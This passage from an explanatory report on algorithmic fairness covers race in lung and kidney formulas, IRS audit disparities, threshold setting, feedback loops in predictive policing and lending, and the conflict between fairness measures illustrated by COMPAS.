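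Elsewhere, adoption is incomplete. Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, surveyed American lung specialists, and about half of the 66 who replied said their laboratories had switched. Nearly all of them were from academic hospitals, so the national rate may be lower. Sixty-four percent favoured the race-neutral equations and 9 percent the race-specific ones. Yet only half correctly answered two questions about how the change would affect results.

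The public seems less convinced. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, in which 40 percent preferred the race-specific lung equations and 28 percent the race-averaged one. Nearly nine in ten were comfortable with an algorithm that used race if their doctor explained why.

### The kidney formula

Doctors estimate kidney function with a formula based on creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. According to *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021), the formula's developers noticed that it consistently underestimated kidney function in Black patients, so they added a term for race. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that this term raised Black patients' estimates by about 16 percent and calls the explanation, that Black Americans have more muscle, a conjecture. Hernandez-Boussard,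 Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, note that the underlying studies did not account for other influences on creatinine, such as diet. Researchers had established an average difference and assumed that every Black patient should get the same increase.

The increase mattered most near a cut-off. Suppose a patient can start collecting waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise be 18 gets 20.9 and cannot start until their kidneys get worse.

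In September 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a version of the formula refitted without race. List, Palevsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, describe how the national transplant network dealt with people whom the old formula had already delayed. In July 2022 the network barred transplant programmes from using race-based estimates. It then gave programmes until 3 January 2024 to identify Black candidates who would have qualified earlier under the new formula, apply to have their waiting time corrected and tell those candidates the result. Changing a formula usually helps only future patients, but here the old laboratory results were still on file, so programmes could work out how much waiting time each person had lost.

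The kidney change went faster than the lung change partly because researchers can measure kidney function directly and check an estimate against it. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes an objection, based on such checks, that estimates without the race term were consistently too low for African American patients. An estimate that is too low can lead to earlier treatment, but it can also alarm a healthy person. Another blood test, for cystatin C, allows doctors to estimate kidney function without using race.

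### Manski's case for keeping race

In *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, the economist Charles Manski (2022) uses a result in decision theory to argue that removing race from risk assessments will harm patients. Suppose a doctor knows the risk of illness given both the facts doctors always use and a further fact, such as race. The doctor can always ignore the further fact, so this knowledge cannot make the best available decision worse. It makes the decision better whenever the further fact changes which treatment is best.

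Leaving race out of a risk estimate can harm patients in either a high-risk or a low-risk group. Suppose the risk of a disease is 3 percent in one racial group and 1 percent in another of equal size, and nothing else in the patients' records distinguishes the groups. An estimate that ignores race will put every patient's risk at 2 percent. If a test is worthwhile above 1.5 percent, doctors will test everyone, including patients in the low-risk group, whom the test is likely to harm more than help. If the test is worthwhile only above 2.5 percent, doctors will test nobody, and patients in the high-risk group will miss a test they need.

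Manski also rejects the demand for a causal explanation. Doctors use a family history of breast cancer to predict a woman's risk without knowing how much of the association comes from shared genes or environment, so he sees no reason to hold race to a stricter standard. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that two medical societies kept race in their calculators, for chest surgery and for fractures, because removing it would have reduced accuracy too much and treated underserved groups unfairly.

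The argument is sound as long as the predicted risk is accurate and concerns the outcome that matters to the patient. Manski accepts this, and quotes a guide in which Obermeyer and colleagues say that a model trained to predict a biased proxy will be biased whatever inputs it uses. If the model predicts medical costs, for example, adding race may only make it better at predicting who gets less care.

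Race-specific lung equations do not meet this condition, even though race improves their predictions. Race helps to predict the volume of a healthy person's lungs, but the doctor needs to know whether this patient is ill. Someone following Manski's reasoning would predict illness or death directly from the volume in litres, age, height and race, and then check whether race improved the prediction. On Burney and Hooper's evidence, race adds little to predictions of death once the volume is known. The kidney formula supports Manski's argument better, because directly measured kidney function is a sound label and race did help to predict it.

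Manski's proof also assumes that one patient's care does not affect another's. This is reasonable for a cancer test but not for a transplant list, where a kidney given to one patient is unavailable to the others. The proof therefore does not establish how to rank people for scarce organs or jobs.

### Using race to correct for poor records

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) gives a different reason to include race. Medical records are often less complete for Black patients, so the same entry can mean different things for different groups.

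Suppose 10 of 100 people in each of two groups have a parent or sibling who had bowel cancer. The records show 9 of the 10 in the first group but only 3 in the second. Among people recorded as having no family history, 1 of 91 in the first group and 7 of 97 in the second actually have one. A model that isn't given group membership has to treat "no family history" as the same evidence of lower risk in both groups.

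Zink and colleagues found signs of this in data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants had more bowel cancer than white participants but were less likely to report a family history of it and more likely to say they did not know their family history. A recorded family history raised the odds of cancer by 74 percent in white participants and made no difference in Black participants.

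The researchers then built one model without race and another that included race and let it change the weight given to family history. The model without race underestimated the risk for Black participants. They made up 66 percent of the half it rated riskiest, compared with 74 percent for the model with race, so including race would lead to more Black people being offered screening. Overall accuracy barely improved, with the AUC rising from 0.606 to 0.613. The main benefit was that predicted risks came closer to actual cancer rates in both groups.

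This remedy works because the fault lies in an input and the label is fairly reliable. Zink and colleagues took cancer cases from state registries and death records as well as participants' own reports, and the result held when they defined the outcome differently. If the records also missed more cancers in Black people, a race term could make the model underestimate how much screening Black people need, as happened with the diabetes model trained on doctors' diagnoses. Zink and colleagues warn about biased labels. Even with a good label, the correction is crude because it also discounts the family history of Black patients who know theirs well. A clinic that helps patients find out their family history will eventually need the correction less.

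### Questions to ask before a finding becomes a rule

A finding that describes a difference without explaining it can be enough to predict a well-measured outcome, but it cannot show that the difference is natural. Looking for the explanation may also turn up a better input. An American calculator for women considering a vaginal birth after a caesarean used to lower the predicted chance of success for Black and Hispanic women. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues report that higher rates of chronic high blood pressure explained the difference. The calculator now uses chronic high blood pressure instead of race, so a Black woman without the condition no longer gets a worse prediction because other Black women have it.

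A research finding may not hold for the people a rule will affect. GLI-2012 drew on 74,187 people in 33 countries, but only 3,545 of them were Black, and all of those lived in the United States. A clinic in Lagos or London that used the "Black" equation was therefore comparing its patients with a small group of Americans. The racial categories may not fit either. In the survey of 43 countries, between 22 and 43 percent of respondents, depending on the calculator, did not see themselves in the groups offered.

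The choice of lung-function equation should depend on the decision the result will be used for. A doctor wants the same result to mean the same danger for every patient, and race-neutral equations suit that purpose. An employer might instead be required to use a scale on which healthy applicants of every race do equally well on average, which calls for race-specific equations. As long as average lung volumes differ by race, a single scale is unlikely to do both, so the two uses could have separate rules. A fire service could also time applicants as they carry a hose upstairs, which is closer to what it needs to know than a percentage of expected lung volume.

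A patient whose disease goes unnoticed loses months or years of treatment. A healthy person with a low reading may face more tests, a higher insurance premium or the loss of a job. These errors harm different people to different degrees, so counting them together hides the choice between them. The people who choose the equation seldom suffer from either error, so there is good reason to consult patients and workers before the equation goes into the machine.

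## Setting thresholds and actions, and the new records they produce

A lung test gives a percentage, but someone has to decide which percentage keeps a person out of the fire service. An agency that uses scores from a trained model must similarly decide where to set the threshold, how many people it can handle, what will happen to those it flags and what it wants to achieve. Two agencies could buy the same model, make these choices differently and burden different groups.

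### How a threshold shifts the burden

Suppose a benefit office scores 1,000 claimants in each of two groups on the chance that their claim contains an error, and the scores are accurate.

| Chance of an error | Claimants in group A | Claimants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 20 |
| 40% | 60 | 180 |
| 5% | 900 | 800 |

If the office has enough staff for 60 investigations, it will investigate only the claims scored at 80 percent, and group A will face twice as many investigations as group B. If it has enough staff for 300, it will also investigate the claims scored at 40 percent. Group B will then face twice as many investigations as group A, 200 compared with 100, even though the scores are the same. Of the people investigated, 112 in group B and 44 in group A will have made correct claims.

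Liu and colleagues note that a threshold can come from a budget, as here, or from weighing the costs of different mistakes. Suppose an investigation takes 400 dollars of staff time and recovers 2,000 dollars when there is an error. It pays for itself if the chance of an error is above 400 / 2,000, or 20 percent, so the office should investigate all 300. But if the office also counts the claimant's time and worry, and values that burden at 600 dollars, the threshold rises to 1,000 / 2,000, or 50 percent, and only 60 investigations are worthwhile. An office that ignores the burden on claimants also decides, probably without noticing, which group it will investigate more.

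The burden also depends on what a flag leads to. If the office sent flagged claimants an adviser to help them correct their forms, a flag would help them. The 45 people in group A and 40 in group B whose errors the office overlooked would then have reason to complain. American courts use the same predictions of missed hearings to decide whom to jail and whom to release under supervision. In Cook County, Illinois, supervision means electronic monitoring, while a pilot in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services.

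### Who gets a tax audit in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects American taxes and pays the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the income of low- and middle-income workers, especially those with children. About 19 percent of taxpayers claimed it in 2014. In recent years, returns claiming the credit have made up about 40 percent or more of audits of individuals. The IRS conducts most of these audits by mail and usually holds back the refund until the audit ends. If the taxpayer doesn't reply in time, the agency generally disallows the claim.

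*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the chance that each taxpayer was Black. Such estimates can make the racial gap in audit rates look too small or too large, so the researchers calculated it in two ways that err in opposite directions.

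Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 taxpayers each. The first is 80 percent Black and has 29 audits. The second is 20 percent Black and has 14. One method divides the audits in each neighbourhood according to its racial make-up. This assigns 26 audits to the 1,000 Black taxpayers and 17 to the 1,000 others, a gap of 0.9 percentage points. The estimate is too low if audits within each neighbourhood fall mainly on Black residents.

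The other method measures how the audit rate changes with the Black share of the population. The rate rises by 1.5 percentage points as that share rises by 60 points, which implies a gap of 2.5 points between an all-Black area and one with no Black residents. This estimate is too high if the IRS audits people of every race more in mostly Black areas. If both things are true, the real gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues found evidence of both in about 2.5 million tax records that they matched to North Carolina voters who had stated their race.

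The two methods gave national gaps of 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, which means the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit, but that explained only part of the gap. Among people who claimed it, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. The gap was especially large for unmarried men who claimed dependants.

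#### Overclaimed credits and unpaid tax

Differences in unpaid tax do not fully explain why the IRS audited Black claimants more. The researchers estimated audit rates for people who owed similar amounts, and Black claimants had the higher rate at every level of unpaid tax. They used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers from 2010 to 2014, because ordinary audits do not show what unaudited taxpayers owed.

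The researchers also used the random audits to test other ways of choosing whom to audit. They treated the claimants in this sample as the whole population, ranked them by different criteria and picked the top 1.45 percent, the share of claimants the IRS audited in practice. The table gives the lower of their two estimates of the gap.

| How to choose claimants for audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
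|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Most overclaimed credit, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Most overclaimed credit, actual | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Most unpaid tax of any kind, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Most unpaid tax of any kind, actual | 0.74% | 1.63% |

No agency could use the rows marked "actual", because nobody knows the amounts before an audit. But they separate the effect of the aim from the effect of prediction errors. When the aim widened from overclaimed credits to all unpaid tax, the gap reversed. The IRS keeps its formulas secret, but public documents describe its main programme for auditing these claimants as a search for overclaimed credits.

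Elzayn and colleagues also compared choosing audits to find any error above $100 with choosing them to find the most money. Aiming for the most money lowered Black claimants' relative audit rate when the target was all unpaid tax, but raised it when the target was overclaimed credits.

The aim matters because the two groups tend to make different errors. About 27 percent of Black claimants' returns wrongly claimed a dependant, compared with 16 percent of other claimants' returns. The rules are hard on some families. For example, a man who lives with his unmarried partner and helps support her child generally cannot claim the child. But business owners who hide so much income that they appear to qualify for the credit owe the largest sums, and they are disproportionately not Black. An overclaimed credit cannot exceed the maximum credit, which was 6,143 dollars in 2014, while hidden income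 has no such limit.

The difference between the predicted and actual rows for overclaimed credits suggests that prediction errors widened the gap further. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child. The father's identity was missing for 54 percent of children on Black claimants' returns and 37 percent of children on others', so a Black father's valid claim is harder to verify. When the researchers removed six inputs closely associated with race from their own model of overclaimed credits, the gap shrank substantially and the model found about as much money as before.

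Pursuing all unpaid tax would cost more per audit. Among returns that claim the credit, those with substantial business income cost the IRS about 370 dollars each to audit, compared with 23 dollars for the others. The extra tax found would more than cover the difference, but an agency with a fixed number of trained auditors would have to do fewer audits.

The new aim would also treat the groups unequally. The predictions suggest that the IRS would audit other claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants, although Black claimants tended to have more unpaid tax, except among those who owed the most. This is easy to defend if the agency's job is to recover the most money, but harder if everyone who owes tax should face a similar risk of audit.

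#### What the IRS has changed

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the racial disparity in May 2023. In a letter that September, the IRS (2023) promised substantially fewer audits by mail of refundable credits. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the responsible division started 86,521 audits of the credit in fiscal 2024, down 53 percent from 183,607 the year before. The division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107.

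Auditing fewer people reduces the harm but does not by itself make selection more even. If every claimant's chance of an audit had fallen by 53 percent, the rates in the table would have dropped from 3.00 to 1.41 percent and from 1.04 to 0.49 percent. The gap in percentage points would have halved, but Black claimants would still have been nearly three times as likely to be audited.

The IRS also changed how it selects returns, introducing a new scoring model in 2024 and starting to develop two pilots, one of which looks for wrongly claimed business expenses. It worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in parents' missing identity numbers, though fathers' numbers are still missing more often for Black and Hispanic families. TIGTA criticised the IRS for having no measurable goal for reducing the racial disparity, and the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every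 year. The advisory Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024) called the changes promising but could not tell from the available data whether they would work.

The number of audits then fell for a separate reason, staff cuts. Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* reports that the IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024. According to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*, audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025. Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reports that middle-income earners remain the least likely to be audited. These figures cannot show whether the racial gap has narrowed.

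### Predicting risk and choosing whom to help

An agency that wants to help people needs to know who is at risk and whether its help would work for them. In an example Liu and colleagues borrow, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain, because the umbrella works whenever it rains. A doctor choosing a drug has to know whether this patient will do better with it than without it, which a forecast of how ill the patient will become does not show.

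Let *Y*(0) be whether a bad outcome happens if the agency does nothing, and *Y*(1) whether it happens if the agency acts. The agency can choose people by either of these quantities:

risk: E[*Y*(0) | *X*]

benefit: E[*Y*(0) − *Y*(1) | *X*]

Suppose a job centre has 100 places on a course. Of 100 people with few qualifications, 90 will still be unemployed in a year if they don't take the course, and 88 if they do. Of another 100 people, whose skills are slightly out of date, 50 will be unemployed if they don't take it, and 30 if they do. A centre that chooses by risk will give the places to the first group and prevent two cases of long-term unemployment. If it chose by benefit, it would give them to the second group and prevent 20.

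An American programme scored people claiming unemployment insurance from 1 to 20 on how long they were likely to need payments, and required those with high scores to attend employment services. Liu and colleagues describe an evaluation with a better prediction model than other states had used, but predicted time on benefits was still generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

In Cook County, a chart based on risk scores recommended which defendants judges should release under supervision. Liu and colleagues estimate that electronic monitoring reduced missed court dates more for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic defendants. Choosing by risk alone could therefore lead to surveillance of some people who would gain little from it. Monitoring can also leave defendants worse off, because it gives them more conditions to break. The researchers consider these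 estimates too preliminary to settle policy.

Predicting risk is enough if the action works for nearly everyone who needs it. Researchers in Los Angeles County predict who is likely to become homeless so that outreach workers can offer them money for their most pressing needs. If such a payment prevents most cases, small differences in its effect between people hardly matter. An agency may also think it right to put the worst-off people first even if others would benefit more. Liu and colleagues accept this as a moral position but object when an agency presents it as efficient.

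Benefit is harder to estimate than risk, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help. The most reliable way to estimate it is to assign help at random, for example by lottery when there are too few places. A trial at Georgia State University found that an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. In Wisconsin, an observational study of a system that predicts which pupils will drop out found weak effects or none. Both systems identified students in difficulty, but only the first has good evidence that it helped them.

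### What human review can correct

Agencies often defend a score by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, which is a safeguard only if that person has information the model lacks, and the time and authority to act on it. In the IRS's main programme for auditing the tax credit, software selects the returns without review by an examiner.

People who review scores may change too little or ignore good advice. In the care management programme that used medical costs as its label, doctors corrected only a small part of the racial disparity. Liu and colleagues describe a large trial that randomly gave some employment caseworkers a tool recommending the programme likely to help each client most. The caseworkers largely ignored it. A widely used hospital model for sepsis gave alerts for 18 percent of patients yet missed 67 percent of those who had sepsis. Staff who receive so many false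 alarms may stop paying attention to the true ones.

An agency can learn what its reviewers contribute by recording their decisions before and after they see the score. It can then check, for each group, how often reviewers changed their decisions and whether the changes were improvements. Counting how often reviewers reject a recommendation is not enough, because a prejudiced reviewer may reject the correct ones.

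### Unanswered letters in tax audits

An action also leaves a record, which can affect later decisions. The IRS judges its audits partly by the share in which it finds no error. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the IRS counts an audit as having found an error if the taxpayer never answers its letters. IRS research suggests that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. The division that audits refundable credits uses past results to plan new audits, so it could choose people who tend not to reply over people who owe money.

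Suppose the IRS audits 100 returns from each of two groups by mail, and 30 returns in each group contain an error. Everyone with an error replies, but 7 of the other 70 taxpayers in the first group and 35 of the other 70 in the second do not. The agency counts a missing reply as an error, so it will record 37 errors in the first group and 65 in the second. If it then moves audits to the second group, it will get more unanswered letters there, which will seem to confirm its choice.

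GAO described this as a risk but did not show that it had widened the racial gap. Elzayn and colleagues found comparable gaps in returns from 2010 to 2018, so the gap showed no sign of growing out of control. The IRS also runs random audits, which its earlier choices cannot distort. GAO recommended that the agency calculate its results without the unanswered cases. In January 2025 the IRS said it would include those figures in a review that June.

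### How patrols can follow their own records

The same cycle can arise in policing if officers record crimes only where they patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explain it in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) with a model of one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each crime on file, marked with the neighbourhood where it was recorded. Each morning the police draw a ball, send the officer to that neighbourhood and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball for that neighbourhood. The aim is to match each neighbourhood's share of patrols to its share of crime.

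Suppose crime is equally common in both places, but the file starts with 60 records from A and 40 from B. Over 100 days the officer goes to A about 60 times and B about 40 times. If one visit in ten turns up a crime, the file gains about 6 records from A and 4 from B, and about 60 percent of its records are still from A. Nothing in the process moves the share back to half. In any one run, chance moves the share up or down in the early days, and it then settles at a level unrelated to crime. If the file starts with one record from each place, the final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

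A small real difference has a larger effect. Suppose a visit to A turns up a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to B 11 percent. B then has 52.4 percent of the crime and should get that share of patrols. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the police plan each round of 1,000 days using only the previous round's records.

1. The officer spends 500 days in each place and finds 50 crimes in A and 55 in B.
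2. B has 52.4 percent of the records, so it gets 524 days in the next round and A gets 476.
3. The officer now finds about 58 crimes in B and 48 in A, so B's share of the records rises to 54.8 percent.

The police divided patrols correctly after one round, but in each later round they counted B's higher crime rate again, on top of the extra patrols it had already caused. Each round multiplies the ratio of B's patrols to A's by 11/10. B gets 72 percent of patrols after ten rounds and 99 percent after 50. Keeping all the old records, as in the urn, slows this, but Ensign and colleagues prove that B still ends up with every patrol.

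#### Adding reports from the public

Residents also report crimes, regardless of where the officer is. Suppose now that the crime rate is 10 percent in A and 20 percent in B, and that reports match these true rates. B should then get two thirds of patrols. The table, derived from Ensign and colleagues' equations, shows the share B eventually gets, depending on how much weight the police give to reports.

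| Weight on public reports | Weight on crimes officers find | B's final share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 91.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 73.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 67.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 66.7% |

With equal weights, B's share of patrols stops rising at 73.2 percent because A's residents keep reporting crimes even when few officers visit. Over 100 days, reports add 5 to A's weighted total and 10 to B's, while the officer's finds add about 1.3 to A's and 7.3 to B's. B then has 17.3 of the 23.7 new records, or 73.2 percent, which matches its share of patrols. Including the officer's finds still counts B's extra patrols as extra crime, so B's share stays slightly too high unless the police ignore those finds.

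Relying on reports alone ends the loop but brings in the public's own reporting habits, as in the simulation of Bogotá.

#### Filtering the new records

Ensign and colleagues propose that police keep only some records of the crimes officers find, with each record's chance of being kept equal to the other neighbourhood's share of patrols. Suppose an officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in A and 100 in B, and B still has twice the crime rate. The officer will find 90 crimes in A and 20 in B, which makes it look as if A has much more crime. The police then keep 10 percent of the records from A and 90 percent of those from B, or 9 and 18. The remaining records correctly show that B has twice as much crime.

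This works for any division of patrols. If *p* is A's share and *a* and *b* are the true crime rates, the expected numbers of records kept per day are

from A: *p* × *a* × (1 − *p*)

from B: (1 − *p*) × *b* × *p*

The patrol shares cancel, which leaves the ratio *a* to *b*. The police can apply the filter without access to the forecasting software's internals, since they only change its input. Reports from the public need separate treatment, because patrols did not produce them.

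In the example, the filter discards 83 of 110 records, which makes the estimates noisier. Weighting each record by the inverse of the patrol share corrects the same bias without discarding any records, but it has the usual limits of reweighting. Both methods assume that an officer is equally likely to notice and record a given crime in either place. If officers search people in A more aggressively, the filtered file will still exaggerate crime there.

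### The Oakland simulation

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the idea with data from Oakland, California. Ensign and colleagues report that Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's forecasting method on past police records of drug crime, and estimated actual drug use from public health data and a synthetic population. When crimes found on patrol went back into the model, its forecasts moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use and kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods.

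Ensign and colleagues tested their filter on the same data. The area with the most police records had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7. Estimated drug use was much closer, at 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.36 in the second, so the first should have received 61 percent of the patrols sent to the two areas. In the urn model, it ended up with all of them. With PredPol's method, the results varied widely from run to run and did not settle at 61 percent. The filter brought the average close to that share, though the forecasts remained noisy.

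Police in Oakland were not using these forecasts to patrol. In the simulation, the researchers chose how officers would respond and how often they would find crime. PredPol's stated policy is to leave out arrests and drug offences, which would remove the records that drive the simulated loop. The result therefore shows what the method can do with such records, but does not measure what happened in any city that bought the software.

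Field data support part of the feedback loop. The study of speeding in ten American cities showed that where police patrol affects what they record, but it did not test whether police then used those records to decide where to go next. To test that, a city could randomly vary its use of forecasts and compare the resulting records with an independent count of crime.

### Retraining on accepted applicants

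A similar loop can arise when a lender retrains its model on the applicants it accepted. People may also change their behaviour in response to a model, for example by closing a credit card to raise their score. Earlier mathematical work showed that, under certain conditions, a lender that keeps retraining on new data will settle on a model that suits the population it has helped to shape. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this guarantee can fail when the lender sees outcomes only for people it accepted.

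Their proof uses an extreme case. Every applicant would repay, but 90 percent have one value of some trait and 10 percent have the other. The lender's simple model can either ignore the trait or favour the smaller group. If trained on everyone's outcomes, the model would ignore the trait and accept all applicants. But if it starts by favouring the smaller group even slightly, the lender accepts only that group. They all repay, and training on those repayments makes the model favour them as strongly as it can. The lender keeps rejecting 90 percent of the applicants who would repay, while its records show a perfect repayment rate. The error occurs even if no applicant changes their behaviour.

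Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected applicants in the training data. The lender doesn't know whether they would have repaid, but it can set a range for the probability, such as 60 to 90 percent, and train the model to limit its worst-case loss within that range. They prove that the result of each retraining then stays within a certain distance of the result the lender would get if it knew every applicant's outcome. The distance shrinks as the ranges narrow and as the lender accepts more people. In a lending simulation, their method performed almost as well as retraining with full information.

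The protection depends on the range being correct. A range of 0 to 100 percent is always correct but of little use to the lender, while a narrow range based on past customers may be wrong for people the lender has always rejected. Lending to a few of these people, chosen at random, would show whether the range is right.

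## Auditing for unfairness when the records are biased

A fairness audit tests whether a decision procedure treats or affects groups differently, usually by comparing the procedure's decisions with recorded outcomes. If those records are biased, the audit can raise a false alarm or miss real unfairness. For example, a lender that rejects most of its good applicants can still look faultless in an audit of only its repayment records.

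### Measures of unfairness

Suppose for now that the records are perfect. A benefit office scores claims from 1,000 homeowners and 1,000 tenants, and flags those with high scores for investigation. Tenants' claims contain more errors because people forget to report rent changes.

| | Homeowners | Tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, claim has an error | 120 | 240 |
| Flagged, claim is correct | 80 | 160 |
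| Not flagged, claim has an error | 80 | 60 |
| Not flagged, claim is correct | 720 | 540 |

An auditor can calculate four common measures from these counts.

| Measure | What it compares | Homeowners | Tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | Flagged people with the whole group | 200 / 1,000 = 20% | 400 / 1,000 = 40% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people with everyone whose claim is correct | 80 / 800 = 10% | 160 / 700 = 23% |
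| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people with everyone flagged | 80 / 200 = 40% | 160 / 400 = 40% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people with the whole group | 80 / 1,000 = 8% | 160 / 1,000 = 16% |

A fifth measure is calibration. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often in each group. The score here has two levels, and in both groups 60 percent of high-scoring claims and 10 percent of low-scoring claims contain an error. The system is therefore fair by calibration and by the false discovery rate, and unfair to tenants by the other three measures.

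Better software could not make all five measures equal across groups. The false positive share is the flagging rate multiplied by the false discovery rate, so two groups with the same flagging rate and false discovery rate also have the same false positive share. The false positive rate is that share divided by the proportion of the group without the outcome. If the base rates differ, the two groups will therefore have different false positive rates, unless the system never flags anyone wrongly.

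Many people would not insist on equal flagging rates, but the conflict remains without them. Let *p* be the base rate, *d* the false discovery rate and *m* the share of true cases that the system misses. Then

false positive rate = (1 − *m*) × *p* / (1 − *p*) × *d* / (1 − *d*)

If two groups have the same *d* and the same *m*, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The only exception is a system with no false flags, where *d* is 0.

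The office could still make the false positive rates equal. To bring the tenants' rate down to 10 percent, it would have to flag only 175 of the 400 high-scoring tenants. It would then find 105 errors among tenants instead of 240. It would also investigate every homeowner with a 60 percent chance of an error while ignoring more than half of the tenants with the same chance.

The false positive rate also depends on who else is in the group. If another 700 tenants with very simple claims joined the scheme, and none of them made an error or got a flag, the tenants' rate would halve to 11 percent, even though the office had not changed how it treated anybody.

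### The dispute over COMPAS

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a score that Broward County used to predict reoffending. For *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among people who faced no new charges, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who were charged again, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reported similar overall accuracy for the two groups, at 59 percent for white defendants and 63 percent for Black defendants.

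*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) recounts the dispute over the analysis. Researchers at Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both races, and other critics found the score calibrated. Several groups of mathematicians and statisticians then showed that both sides could be right about the same data. The recorded reoffending rate was about 12 percentage points higher among Black defendants, and when those rates differ, a score that is equally reliable for both groups will generally have unequal error rates.

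Choosing between the measures means deciding whose concern to prioritize. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the false positive rate, which is the chance of getting a high score anyway. A judge needs calibration, so that a score means the same thing for every defendant. Both concerns are legitimate, and statistical tests cannot determine which matters more.

ProPublica also mistakenly kept people with less than two years of follow-up in its data if they had reoffended, but left them out if they had not. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. It had little effect on the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still held. But the false discovery rate was too low, because the extra reoffenders made high scores look more reliable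 than they were.

A larger problem remains even after that error is corrected. Both sides judged the score against new arrests or charges, which show only the offences that police and prosecutors acted on.

### How biased records mislead an audit

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom truly have the outcome. A model flags 200 people in each group, 150 of them correctly. The model treats the groups identically, but the records include only half of the true cases in group A and all of them in group B. Within each group, being flagged doesn't affect whether a true case is recorded.

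| | Group A, in fact | Group A, in the records | Group B, in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, has the outcome | 150 | 75 | 150 |
| Flagged, does not have it | 50 | 125 | 50 |
| Not flagged, has the outcome | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Not flagged, does not have it | 750 | 775 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 6.25% | 13.9% | 6.25% |
| False discovery rate | 25% | 62.5% | 25% |
| Share of cases missed | 25% | 25% | 25% |

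The records count 125 of the model's flags in group A as false, but 75 of them are correct. An auditor using the records would report that the model wrongly flags people in group A more than twice as often as other people.

If the records omit flagged and unflagged cases at the same rate, they still give the correct share of cases that the system failed to flag. An auditor with good reason to believe that the rates are equal could rely on that measure. Often they will differ, because a flag may lead to the investigation that creates the record.

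Suppose the developer then adjusts the model to pass the audit by withdrawing flags from group A at random until its measured false positive rate is 6.25 percent. That leaves 90 flags, of which about 68 are right and 22 wrong. The true false positive rate is now 2.8 percent in group A and still 6.25 percent in group B. If a flag means an investigation, blameless people in group B are now more than twice as likely to face one as those in group A. If a flag means an offer of medical care, group A is worse off, because the model now misses 66 percent of its ill members and only 25 percent of group B's.

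### How much error would overturn a finding

Fogliato and colleagues developed a sensitivity analysis for auditors who cannot tell how many cases the records miss. Let α be the share of a group who have the outcome without any record of it, *n* the share with no recorded outcome, and *w* the share whom the model flagged and who have no recorded outcome. The true false positive rate must then lie between

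(*w* − α) / (*n* − α) and *w* / (*n* − α)

The lower limit applies if the model flagged all the hidden cases, and the upper limit if it flagged none. For group A, *w* is 0.125, *n* is 0.9 and α is 0.1, so the true rate is between 3.1 and 15.6 percent. Someone who knew that the records missed 100 cases, but not which ones, could no longer tell which group the model treated worse.

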